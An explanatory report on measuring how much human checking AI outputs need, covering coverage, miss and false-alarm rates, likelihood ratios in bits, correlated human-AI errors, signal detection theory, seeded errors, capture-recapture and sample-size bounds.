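# How much human checking AI outputs need, and what changes when people and AI make the same mistakes

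## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Human checking means that a person examines an AI system's output and accepts or rejects it before anyone relies on it. Radiologists do this with AI readings of scans, programmers with AI-written code, and analysts with AI-written reports. Their time is limited. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe scientific problems on which AI systems can produce candidate solutions faster than experts can review them. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can verify the claims produced by AI systems that carry out research. The phrase "a human reviewed it" is not very informative, because it doesn't specify how much the person examined or how well they examined it.

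*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) illustrates a model of partial checking with an analyst who must decide whether to approve an AI-written report of 40 factual claims, two of them false, and has time to check five. She picks the five at random and approves the report if they all hold up. Even though she never errs about a claim she has checked, the chance that she picks neither false claim and approves the report is (35/40) × (34/39), or 76%.

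If she instead has all the time she wants but poorer judgement, she reads all 40 claims but recognises a false one only half the time. If missing one false claim is independent of missing the other, she approves the faulty report one time in four. That is better than before, but she can't improve on it by checking more claims, because she has already read them all.

### Three questions in one

The question "How much checking?" covers how many outputs to examine, how closely to examine each one, and how much a pass should raise anyone's confidence. A check is a person's examination of one AI output, ending in a verdict of pass or fail. Coverage is the share of outputs (or of claims within one output) that a person examines. The hurried analyst's coverage was 12.5%. Her error rates reflect how closely she looks. How much her pass should raise anyone's confidence depends on her coverage, her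 error rates, and how good the AI's reports were before she checked any.

Financial auditors have long distinguished between coverage and scrutiny. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), describes two risks. Sampling risk is the chance that the examined items differ from the rest, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Nonsampling risk covers everything else that can go wrong. An auditor may examine every transaction and still fail to recognise a misstatement, or may use a procedure that could never have revealed it. Asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books, for instance, will not reveal debts that were never recorded. Similarly, checking every claim in an AI-written report cannot reveal what the report leaves out.

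The standard, in the wording in force until 15 December 2026, adds that adequate planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. We can't assume this is true of people who check AI output. It is largely an empirical question, and much of the argument over human review depends on the answer.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 900 of them correct, and a person checks them all. She passes every correct output and one in ten of the wrong ones.

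| | Output is right (900) | Output is wrong (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Checker passes it | 900 correct passes | 10 misses |
| Checker fails it | 0 false alarms | 90 catches |

The miss rate is the probability that a checker passes an output that is wrong, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is the probability that she fails an output that is right, here zero. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table. People often confuse the miss rate with the share of passed outputs that are wrong, which is calculated along the top row and is 10 out of 910, or 1.1%. That share depends on how good the AI is, while the miss rate depends on what sort of mistakes the AI makes but not necessarily on how good it is.

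Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds that an output is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so 90% becomes 9 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the verdict is if the output is right than if it is wrong. For a pass, it equals (1 − false-alarm rate) / miss rate. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a short proof of the rule. The probability that an output is right and passes is P(right) × P(pass if right), and the probability that it is wrong and passes is P(wrong) × P(pass if wrong). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds after a pass, which equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.1 = 10, so a pass raises the odds from 9:1 to 90:1, and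 confidence from 90% to 98.9%. This matches the table, where 900 right outputs and 10 wrong ones pass.

The checker's seniority and the hours she spent matter only to the extent that they change the two rates in the formula. A reviewer who passes everything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so her approval doesn't change the odds.

False alarms only slightly weaken the evidence that a pass provides. If the checker also fails 20% of the right outputs, the likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 10 to 8, and the odds that a passed output is right drop from 90:1 to 72:1. But the checker now fails 180 right outputs along with 90 wrong ones, so a rejected output is still twice as likely to be right as wrong. When the AI is usually right, even a moderate false-alarm rate means that many rejected outputs are right, and someone has to go through the rejects again.

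Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding, and in base 2 the unit is the bit. Evidence that doubles the odds adds one bit. The pass in the example multiplied the odds by 10, so it adds log2(10), or 3.3 bits. The AI's record of 9 to 1 was 3.2 bits before the check, which brings the passed output to 6.5 bits. Alan Turing used a version of this scale for codebreaking in 1941, with a smaller unit that he called the deciban, as his colleague I. J. Good recounts in *Weight of Evidence*. A bit is about three decibans, and the pass in the example adds exactly ten. Good thought one deciban, which multiplies the odds by about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in evidence that human judgement can perceive.

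An advantage of measuring a verdict in bits is that the measure doesn't depend on the starting probability. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, doubles even odds five times, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and then 97%. Each doubling is one bit, though the last adds only three percentage points. A 3.3-bit pass raises the probability that an output is correct from 50% to 91%, or from 99% to 99.9%. The second increase is only 0.9 percentage points, but it cuts the remaining errors by a factor of ten.

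We can measure the hurried analyst's approval on the same scale. A sound report always passes her five-claim check, and a report with two false claims passes 76% of the time, so her pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and provides 0.4 bits of evidence. If she initially thought the report was equally likely to be sound or to contain two false claims, the pass should raise her probability that it is sound to 57%. Her verdicts on the five claims were all correct, but her verdict on the whole report was much less informative because it also covered 35 claims she had not seen.

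How many bits are enough depends on the stakes. Bańka and Chudziak derive the rule for a user who gains from accepting a right output and loses from accepting a wrong one. Expressed as odds, the rule is that accepting is worthwhile when the odds that the output is right are at least the ratio of loss to gain. If a wrong output does 500 times as much harm as a right one does good, the user needs odds of 500 to 1. Starting from 9 to 1, that takes 5.8 bits. One check of the kind above supplies only 3.3 bits, so the obvious remedy is to ask for a second check.

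### Two judges and the same mistakes

A second checker with the same error rates would add another factor of 10, bringing the total to 6.6 bits and the odds to 900 to 1. This holds only if she passes just one of the ten wrong outputs, out of 100, that the first checker passed, the same rate at which she passes other wrong outputs. If she passes all ten, her approval adds nothing.

The condition is conditional independence, which means that once we know whether an output is right, one judge's verdict tells us nothing more about the other's. Two accurate judges will agree most of the time because both respond to whether the output is right, and this agreement is harmless. Agreement is harmful when, within the wrong outputs alone or the right outputs alone, it occurs more often than chance would predict. Good points out that bits add in this simple way only if the pieces of evidence are independent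 both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) adds that the dependence between AI judges' errors can differ between the two cases.

The AI is also a judge, because its answer to a question is evidence about the truth. Suppose a person and an AI system answer the same 1,000 questions separately, so the person doesn't see the AI's answers. The person gets 800 right and the AI gets 900 right.

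| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the errors were unrelated, both judges would be wrong on 20% of 10% of the questions, or 20 questions. They are both wrong on 60. Errors are correlated when two judges are wrong on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the difference between the actual and predicted rates the excess joint error, which here is 6% − 2% = 4%.

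To get a number on a familiar scale, statisticians use the correlation coefficient for a two-by-two table, φ (phi). With a for both right, b for only the human right, c for only the AI right and d for both wrong, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

*Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) lists the correlation between errors, ρ, among ten ways to measure how differently a set of judges fail. It is zero when the errors are unrelated and positive when they coincide more often than they would by chance. For the table above, it is (760 × 60 − 40 × 140) / 120,000, or 0.33.

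In this table, a correlation of 0.33 between the person's errors and the AI's halves the correction rate, which is the share of the AI's errors on which the person is right and the thing a user wants from a human checker. If the errors were unrelated, the rate would be 80%, the person's ordinary accuracy. Here it is 40 out of 100, although the person's overall accuracy is unchanged. For the same reason, a miss rate measured on one set of mistakes does not carry over to another. This person errs on 20% of questions in general but on 60% of those the AI gets wrong.

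φ needs some care in reading. When the two error rates differ it cannot reach 1. If the human in the example were wrong on every one of the AI's 100 errors, and so corrected none of them, φ would be only 0.67. Values from tables with different error rates are therefore hard to compare, and the correction rate is often the plainer figure. Pooling is another trap. Two judges may be independent on true claims and independent on false claims, and still show a positive φ over the whole set because both find false claims harder. To test conditional independence one has to draw up the table for true and false claims separately. And on questions with more than two possible answers, "both wrong" includes cases in which the human and the AI gave different wrong answers, where their disagreement would at least have raised an alarm.

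A positive φ also does not reveal its cause. The person and the AI may have learned from the same sources, but according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), differences in difficulty between items can make errors coincide without any such link. Suppose half the questions are easy and nobody gets them wrong, while on the hard half each judge errs 40% of the time, independently of the other. Each is then wrong on 20% of the whole set, both are wrong on 8% instead of the expected 4%, and φ is 0.25. The cause doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer on which both agree, as long as she cannot tell hard questions from easy ones, but it matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. A checker trained on other sources may help with a shared misconception, but will help less with a question that is hard for everyone.

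### Two kinds of correlation

"The errors are correlated" can also mean that the AI's own errors tend to occur together across many outputs. An AI system that misreads one exchange rate may get every report that uses it wrong. An accountant who knows the rate will catch the mistake in each report she opens, so her errors and the AI's are not correlated in the sense of the two-by-two table. Conversely, the AI's mistakes may be scattered at random over its outputs, while the person who checks them relies on the same outdated handbook and misses every one.

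This report uses "correlated errors" for mistakes that the human and the AI tend to make on the same output, and "clustered errors" for AI mistakes that bunch together across outputs. Correlation determines how strongly a checker's approval indicates that the output is correct. Clustering affects how much can be inferred about unchecked outputs, because a sampler learns less about the rest from a hundred reports built on one template than from a hundred unrelated ones. Checking more outputs, spread over different kinds, helps with clustering but not with a checker who shares the AI's blind spots.

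### Where the evidence comes from

Several kinds of evidence bear on these quantities. An organisation can plant known mistakes among real outputs (seeded errors) and count how many its checkers find, which gives a miss rate only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant. Sampling theory and information theory give exact results under stated assumptions, often including conditional independence. Records of people and AI systems answering the same questions supply the counts for the two-by-two table, but usually for people who worked separately from the AI. Experiments in which reviewers see the AI's answer are closer to the actual job, but their conditions are artificial. Hospitals, software teams and mathematicians check real outputs, but they may learn late or never whether an output was correct, especially in hospitals.

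## Ways to measure how much checking an expert does

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers have 1,000 minutes each to check them. Reviewer A spends one minute on each output and finds 20 errors. Reviewer B spends four minutes on each of 250 outputs chosen at random. Her sample contains 12.5 errors on average, and she finds 90% of them, or about 11. Neither reviewer rejects a correct output, and each fixes the errors she finds.

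| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | 25% |
| Errors found | 20 | about 11 |
| Share of errors found in the outputs examined | 40% | 90% |
| Error rate that the finds suggest (true rate: 5%) | 2% | 4.5% |
| Error rate after the check | 3% | 3.9% |

A and B spent the same number of minutes checking. A removed nearly twice as many errors, so she is the better choice if the outputs are about to go to customers. B gives a better idea of how reliable the AI is. B's estimate of 4.5% is roughly right, although a sample of 250 could easily have given anything from about 2% to 7%. A's estimate of 2% would be too low even if she read a million outputs, because she misses 60% of the errors. Someone who knew this could correct her estimate by dividing the 20 errors she found by 0.4, the share she catches, which gives the true 50. A count of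 errors found is hard to interpret without knowing how good the person is at finding them.

### Minutes spent

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search. If an output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find. Under this formula, a reviewer finds the same share of the remaining errors in each minute. If A finds 40% of errors in one minute, A would find 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%, in four minutes, which is close to B's 90%. A removed more errors because a reviewer finds more in the first minute on a new output than in the fourth minute on one already checked for three minutes. This wouldn't hold for errors that nobody can see in a minute, such as a wrong result that the reviewer can only discover by rerunning the analysis.

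Time spent is easy to log, but judging people by how quickly they finish rewards them for not checking. Lijo imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures. One compares the draft with the companies' filings, fixes both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes without checking the figures.

Spending more time doesn't always make checking better. In an experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. One group explored the evidence without an AI recommendation and took 48.5 seconds per decision, while another group got a plain recommendation and took 28.9 seconds. Their accuracy did not differ significantly. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes earlier research on software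 in which a more formal review process took longer but found no additional defects, and the reviewers' expertise mattered most.

Review time can rise without reviewers checking more carefully. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) cites records from more than 10,000 developers, in which the time spent reviewing each proposed code change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. The reviewers may have become more careful, or the changes may have become longer or harder to follow. Reviewers may also have started using the time differently. For *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 reviewers ranked eight activities from most time-consuming (1) to least (8). Running the code had an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes and 4.91 for AI-written ones.

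A fall in review time is just as ambiguous, as Lijo's model shows. A reviewer who weighs her time against the damage from missed errors should check each draft for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where κ is the number of minutes needed to find an error, q is the AI's error rate and q† is the rate below which checking isn't worth her time. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and causes 600 minutes of damage if it gets through. Then q† is 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft, and errors will get through in 0.85% of them. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, she can spend 50 seconds on each draft and still let errors through in only 0.85%. But if she believes the AI has improved to 1% when it is still wrong 10% of the time, she will record the same 50 seconds on her timesheet while errors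 get through in 8.5% of drafts.

### Coverage

If a reviewer picks outputs without regard to whether they are wrong, the share of all errors she catches is the share of outputs she examines times the share of errors she catches in them. Reviewer A examines every output and catches 40% of the errors in them, so she catches 40% of all errors. Reviewer B examines 25% of outputs and catches 90% of the errors in them, so she catches 22.5% of all errors. A company that reports only that A examines every output leaves out that she misses 60% of the errors.

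Reviewers with a long queue often don't pick outputs at random. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, proposes measuring the share of output that a human must still inspect. It assumes that reviewers start with the outputs about which the AI is least confident. If the confidence scores are any good, this catches more errors per hour than checking a random sample. But errors found this way can't be used to estimate the AI's overall error rate, as errors from a random sample can, because the AI makes more errors in the outputs it is least confident about. It is also hard to say beforehand where the reviewer can stop. The paper calculates the share using a confidence threshold chosen after the errors are known, and warns that no actual reviewer can do so well.

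A check can also fail to test the claim it is meant to cover. Eigner, Süli and Hollós point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) that software checks only the code or formal statement it receives, which may differ from the claim in the research paper. Their framework includes a coverage map that records which check covers each claim, and how. It also includes perturbation tests, in which an auditor changes one constant or data point and reruns the check. If the changed item should affect the result but the check still passes, the check did not use it. A similar test for a human reviewer is to change a figure in a report and see whether she notices.

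### Edits and errors found

Software can count edits automatically, but the counts don't show how carefully an expert checked the text. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* looked at notes that an AI system drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. In the 960 notes with data on edits, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians. A physician may have left a note untouched after reading it carefully and finding it correct, or without reading it at all. Physicians who edited heavily may have caught more errors, or they may have strong views about style.

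What experts edit is more informative than how much they edit. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg deletes one character, while moving a paragraph may count as a hundred changed words. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* classified the changes in notes from 200 encounters and found that clinicians changed clinical facts, such as orders and symptoms, far more often than language style.

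Counting edits can also miss errors that the reviewer noticed. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in some of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts agreed much less with the planted errors than with the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI's rating was wrong, and 17% where it was right. The revisions alone would suggest that the experts could hardly tell wrong ratings from correct ones.

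Counting errors found avoids some of these problems, but the count depends on how many errors there were to find. A reviewer who finds 20 may have found all of them or one in ten. If the AI improves, her count falls even if she checks as well as before. A bonus for each error found would also encourage her to report things that aren't errors.

### Separating skill from willingness to reject

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more outputs. Signal detection theory separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it for people who oversee AI.

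The theory assumes that each output looks suspicious to the checker to some degree, which can be placed on a scale. The degrees of suspicion for correct outputs follow a bell curve, and those for wrong outputs follow the same curve shifted towards the suspicious end. The checker rejects any output beyond a threshold on this scale. The sensitivity, d' (d-prime), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes it as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer.

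We can calculate d' from the false-alarm rate and the hit rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If the curve for right outputs is centred on 0 and the threshold is at t, then z(false-alarm rate) = −t and z(hit rate) = d' − t. Subtracting the first from the second removes the threshold:

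d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two curves is the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A higher c means that the checker needs more evidence before she rejects an output.

Suppose two reviewers check the batch of 1,000 outputs with 50 errors. The strict reviewer catches 80% of the errors and rejects 10% of the correct outputs, while the lenient one catches 50% and rejects 1%.

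| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 | 0 + 2.33 = 2.33 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | 1.16 |
| Errors caught, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Right outputs failed, out of 950 | 95 | 9 or 10 |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 89.5% | 96.6% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 4.5 | 2.0 |

The lenient reviewer catches fewer errors, but she is slightly better at telling right from wrong. If she lowered her threshold until she failed 10% of right outputs, the theory predicts that she would catch 85% of errors, more than the strict reviewer does. Changing her instructions might be enough. If her d' were low, she would need training or better tools instead.

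At her present threshold, however, the lenient reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that an output is right. Her pass only doubles the odds, while a pass from the strict reviewer multiplies them by 4.5. So d' is useful for deciding how to improve a reviewer, but anyone relying on her verdicts needs both her hit rate and her false-alarm rate. The share of correct verdicts is a poor guide for either purpose, because it favours the lenient reviewer by seven percentage points and would give a score of 95% to someone who passed everything unread.

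In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people who worked without AI. Neither d' nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this shift in the threshold.

The threshold also moves with the frequency of errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When targets fell from 50% to 1% of cases, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there. Sensitivity changed by 0.13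 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the threshold, so the true figure may be lower than 1.8.

These were visual searches, which differ from reading a legal brief or a proof. If the effect carries over, a reviewer's miss rate will rise as the AI gets better, even if her skill stays the same. A test in which half the outputs are wrong would also overstate how vigilant she is at work.

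### Planting known errors

To calculate a hit rate, somebody has to know which outputs are wrong. In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, Gan and Gan (2026) explain how an organisation can arrange this by planting errors for reviewers to find. They worry more that reviewers lose their skill when software does the routine checking.

The organisation first specifies the kind of error reviewers must catch and the information they will have. For AI-generated research, this might be sign errors, or leakage between training and test data. Next, it plants such errors in cases that someone has already verified and the reviewers haven't seen. It then tests the same reviewers with and without their usual automated checker. It scores false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get full marks.

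Testing reviewers with and without the automated checker shows how much it adds. In Gan and Gan's model, the d' squared values of independent sources of evidence add together. In their invented example, reviewers reject 5% of correct outputs whether or not they have the checker, but catch 50.0% of errors without it and 91.1% with it. Their d' rises from 1.645 to 2.993, and d' squared from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25. The organisation can compare this with the checker's own d' squared on the same cases. If the checker scores much higher than 6.25 by itself, either some of its evidence duplicates what the reviewers already knew, or they are using it badly, for example by deferring to it when they know better. The comparison does not show which explanation is right.

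Such tests need to be fairly large. With 100 wrong and 100 right cases, the standard error of d' is about 0.25 for the unaided reviewers in this illustration. Adding 300 more right cases cuts it to 0.16, because these reviewers raise so few false alarms that their false-alarm rate is the harder of the two rates to estimate. A test with 100 of each could not rank the strict and lenient reviewers above, because their d' values differ by 0.2 and, by the same approximation, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45. Gan and Gan also note that the formula for d' assumes the two bell curves are equally wide, and that a different index is needed if they aren't.

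In the *EduPanel* test, experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.1. They were much worse at telling correct ratings from incorrect ones than either of the two imaginary reviewers.

Many airports test screeners during everyday work with software that projects images of guns, knives and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. The software records each screener's hit rate, the share of these images they detect. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they resume work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. Because the score counts only hits, a screener could raise it by flagging more bags without getting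 any better at seeing threats.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Riz à Porta and colleagues also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the doctored images. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. If screeners learn to recognise the fakes, their hit rate will overstate how well they find real weapons. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, since screeners found two-thirds of the images realistic.

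Errors planted in text can also be noticeable from the writing alone. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI system to insert contradictions into research papers, and human raters examined 50 of them. They rated 34% as not fitting coherently with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% as obviously AI-written. A reader could flag an awkward passage without understanding what is wrong with the argument.

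Researchers have found ways to reduce such problems, mostly while testing AI reviewers rather than people. For *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers saw the original and altered designs of an experiment side by side and chose the sounder one. After choosing, they learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used one clean copy of each paper to measure false alarms and three copies with errors. Each copy with errors normally had only four, because a paper full of mistakes would be unlike a typical real one. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant, though by the paper's own account this mix may not match the one found in real papers.

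The choice of errors can greatly change the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may also have difficulty with omissions. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, suggests that omissions are especially hard to identify because the reader must notice what is missing. A test with only inserted mistakes would make reviewers who miss omissions look better than they are.

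Even well-made planted errors are limited to mistakes that a test designer can think of, and AI systems may make others. A reviewer's high hit rate on wrong figures is also weak evidence that they would notice when an AI has subtly misread a question. Testing people on real errors that earlier reviewers missed and someone found later partly addresses this, but it leaves out errors that nobody ever found.

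Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more willing to reject. Airports plant errors partly for this reason. It is less clear whether this is better than other uses of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. If an organisation plants errors only during an annual test, the hit rate it measures may not hold for the rest of the year.

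### The correction rate

To measure the correction rate, take questions with known answers, set aside those that the AI answered correctly, and calculate the share of the rest that the person gets right. If the AI's error rate is e, the person's overall accuracy is

accuracy = (1 − e) × accuracy where the AI is right + e × correction rate

When e is small, the second term hardly matters. Suppose the AI answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly and gets 50 wrong. A person correctly answers 940 of the questions the AI got right and 10 of the questions it got wrong. Her overall accuracy is 95%, the same as the AI's, and her correction rate is 20%. Someone who made the same 50 mistakes as the AI would also be 95% accurate, but their correction rate would be 0%.

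People can be much less accurate on the questions an AI gets wrong than on questions overall. In the data of Shi and colleagues, committees of people answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, but only about 37% of those that one of the AI models got wrong.

Unlike the hit rate, the correction rate includes a case only if the reviewer gives the right answer. A reviewer may sense that a diagnosis is wrong and reject it without knowing the correct one. On yes-or-no questions the two rates are the same, because rejecting one answer means giving the other.

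Correction rates also depend on whether people saw the AI's answer first. A rate from people who worked alone shows what they know, while one from people who saw the answer also reflects how readily they defer to it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) took 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence and separated those it got right from those it got wrong. One form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could have been chance. An average over all the questions would have hidden that the benefit was clear only where the AI was right.

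### The difference in the final error rate

The most direct way to measure a check is to compare how many errors remain with it and without it. An organisation can choose at random which outputs to check, then have an auditor examine the final versions without knowing which ones were checked. Lijo defines a similar measure, excess escaped defects, for comparing work done with and without AI.

This measure includes errors that a reviewer introduces. If she changes a correct figure to a wrong one, the final error rate reflects it, but the count of errors found does not. The measure also lets us compare how much time reviewers spend per error removed. Reviewer A spent 1,000 minutes to remove 20 errors, or 50 minutes per error, while B spent about 89 minutes per error. Ignoring the time it takes to fix the errors, A's check is worthwhile if an error that gets through would take up more than 50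 minutes of someone's time later.

*For the record* cites a before-and-after figure from medicine, where human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The drop could be that large because the drafts had so many errors. Reviewer A cuts the error rate by two percentage points when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but with the same skill she would cut it by only 0.4 points if the AI were wrong 1% of the time. The measure therefore depends on both the reviewer and the AI system, so we can't apply it to a better or worse system.

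Auditing also takes a lot of work. Telling a 5% error rate from a 3% one takes about 1,500 audited outputs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. And the auditor may miss the same errors as the reviewer. An auditor who recognised exactly the 20 errors that A recognises, and none of the other 30, would find 20 errors in the batch if A had not checked it and none if A had. She would conclude that A removes every error, when A removes 40% of them.

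### Estimating what two checkers both missed

Without a trusted auditor, one can still learn something from the overlap between the errors two checkers find. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count fish by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many of them turn up in the next catch.

Two people separately check the same outputs. Let a be the number of errors that only the first finds, b the number that only the second finds, m the number that both find and x the unknown number that both miss. Of the errors that the second person found, the first also found a share m/(m + b). If the first person does equally well on the errors that the second missed, then a/(a + x) is the same share, and solving for x gives

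x = a × b / m

A small overlap means that each checker is finding only a small part of what is there, so many errors probably remain.

Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, apply this to a hypothetical conference that receives 1,000 papers. Three AI reviewers look for papers good enough to accept, but the arithmetic is the same as for errors. The reviewers nominate 200 papers, and human experts accept 120. Each reviewer alone nominates 30 of the accepted papers, each pair nominates 6 that the third reviewer passes over, and all three nominate the remaining 12. We want to know how many of the 800 papers that nobody nominated are good enough to accept.

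Reviewer 3 nominated none of the missed papers, so we look only at accepted papers that reviewer 3 did not nominate. Of these, reviewer 1 alone nominated 30, reviewer 2 alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The formula gives 30 × 30 / 6 = 150 missed papers. The reviewers would then have found 120 of 270 acceptable papers, or 44%.

Chang and Zhang call 150 a minimum because they assume only that the reviewers' nominations are positively dependent, not that they are independent. Positive dependence means that reviewer 2 is at least as likely to nominate an acceptable paper if reviewer 1 nominated it as if reviewer 1 hadn't. This is plausible when some papers are easier to recognise than others. Both reviewers tend to nominate the easy papers, which increases the overlap m and makes the estimate a × b / m too low. Under positive dependence, m × x is at least a × b, so x is at least a × b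 / m.

The true number of missed errors can be far above the minimum. Suppose a batch contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and two checkers each find 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, independently within each group. On average, they both find the same 41 errors, each finds 9 that the other misses, and both miss the remaining 41. The formula estimates the number missed by both as 9 × 9 / 41, or about 2. Together the checkers have found only 59 of the 100 errors, but their close agreement suggests that they have found nearly all of them.

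The estimate is too high when checkers specialise in different kinds of error. Suppose there are 50 wrong figures and 50 wrong citations. One checker finds 90% of the figures and 10% of the citations, and the other does the reverse. Both find the same 9 errors, each finds 41 that the other misses, and 9 are missed by both. The formula gives an estimate of 41 × 41 / 9, or about 187, errors missed by both. Chang and Zhang recommend applying the method separately within each specialism in such cases.

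They also show that reviewers can determine how many items they missed only by checking items they didn't select, unless they make assumptions about how their errors are related. In their example, experts would have to read a random 192 of the 800 unnominated papers to estimate the number missed to within 50, with 95% confidence. If at least 150 of the 800 papers are acceptable, the experts should expect to find at least 36 of those in the sample.

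## Statistical results on how many outputs must be checked

People can also use the statistics of random sampling to calculate how many outputs they must check before claiming that an AI system is rarely wrong. The number depends on how low an error rate they want to claim, how often the checker misses errors, whether errors come in groups, and whether they can tolerate a certain rate of errors or only a certain number.

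### Many separate outputs

A company wants to claim that an AI system gets fewer than 1% of its outputs wrong. A checker who never makes mistakes examines a random sample and finds no errors. If the AI were wrong exactly 1% of the time, a sample of n outputs would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ. The company wants this probability to be at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

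Showing with 95% confidence that an AI's error rate is below 1% takes 299 checks with no errors. For an error rate p, the number of checks needed is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n error-free checks rule out error rates above roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A limit ten times as strict takes about ten times as many checks, or 2,995 for an error rate of 0.1%.

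The 95% confidence means that an AI system with an error rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in 20. It isn't the probability that the error rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the company knew beforehand. The difference is small here for someone who started out thinking that every error rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely, because 298 clean checks would make them 95% sure that the rate is below 1%.

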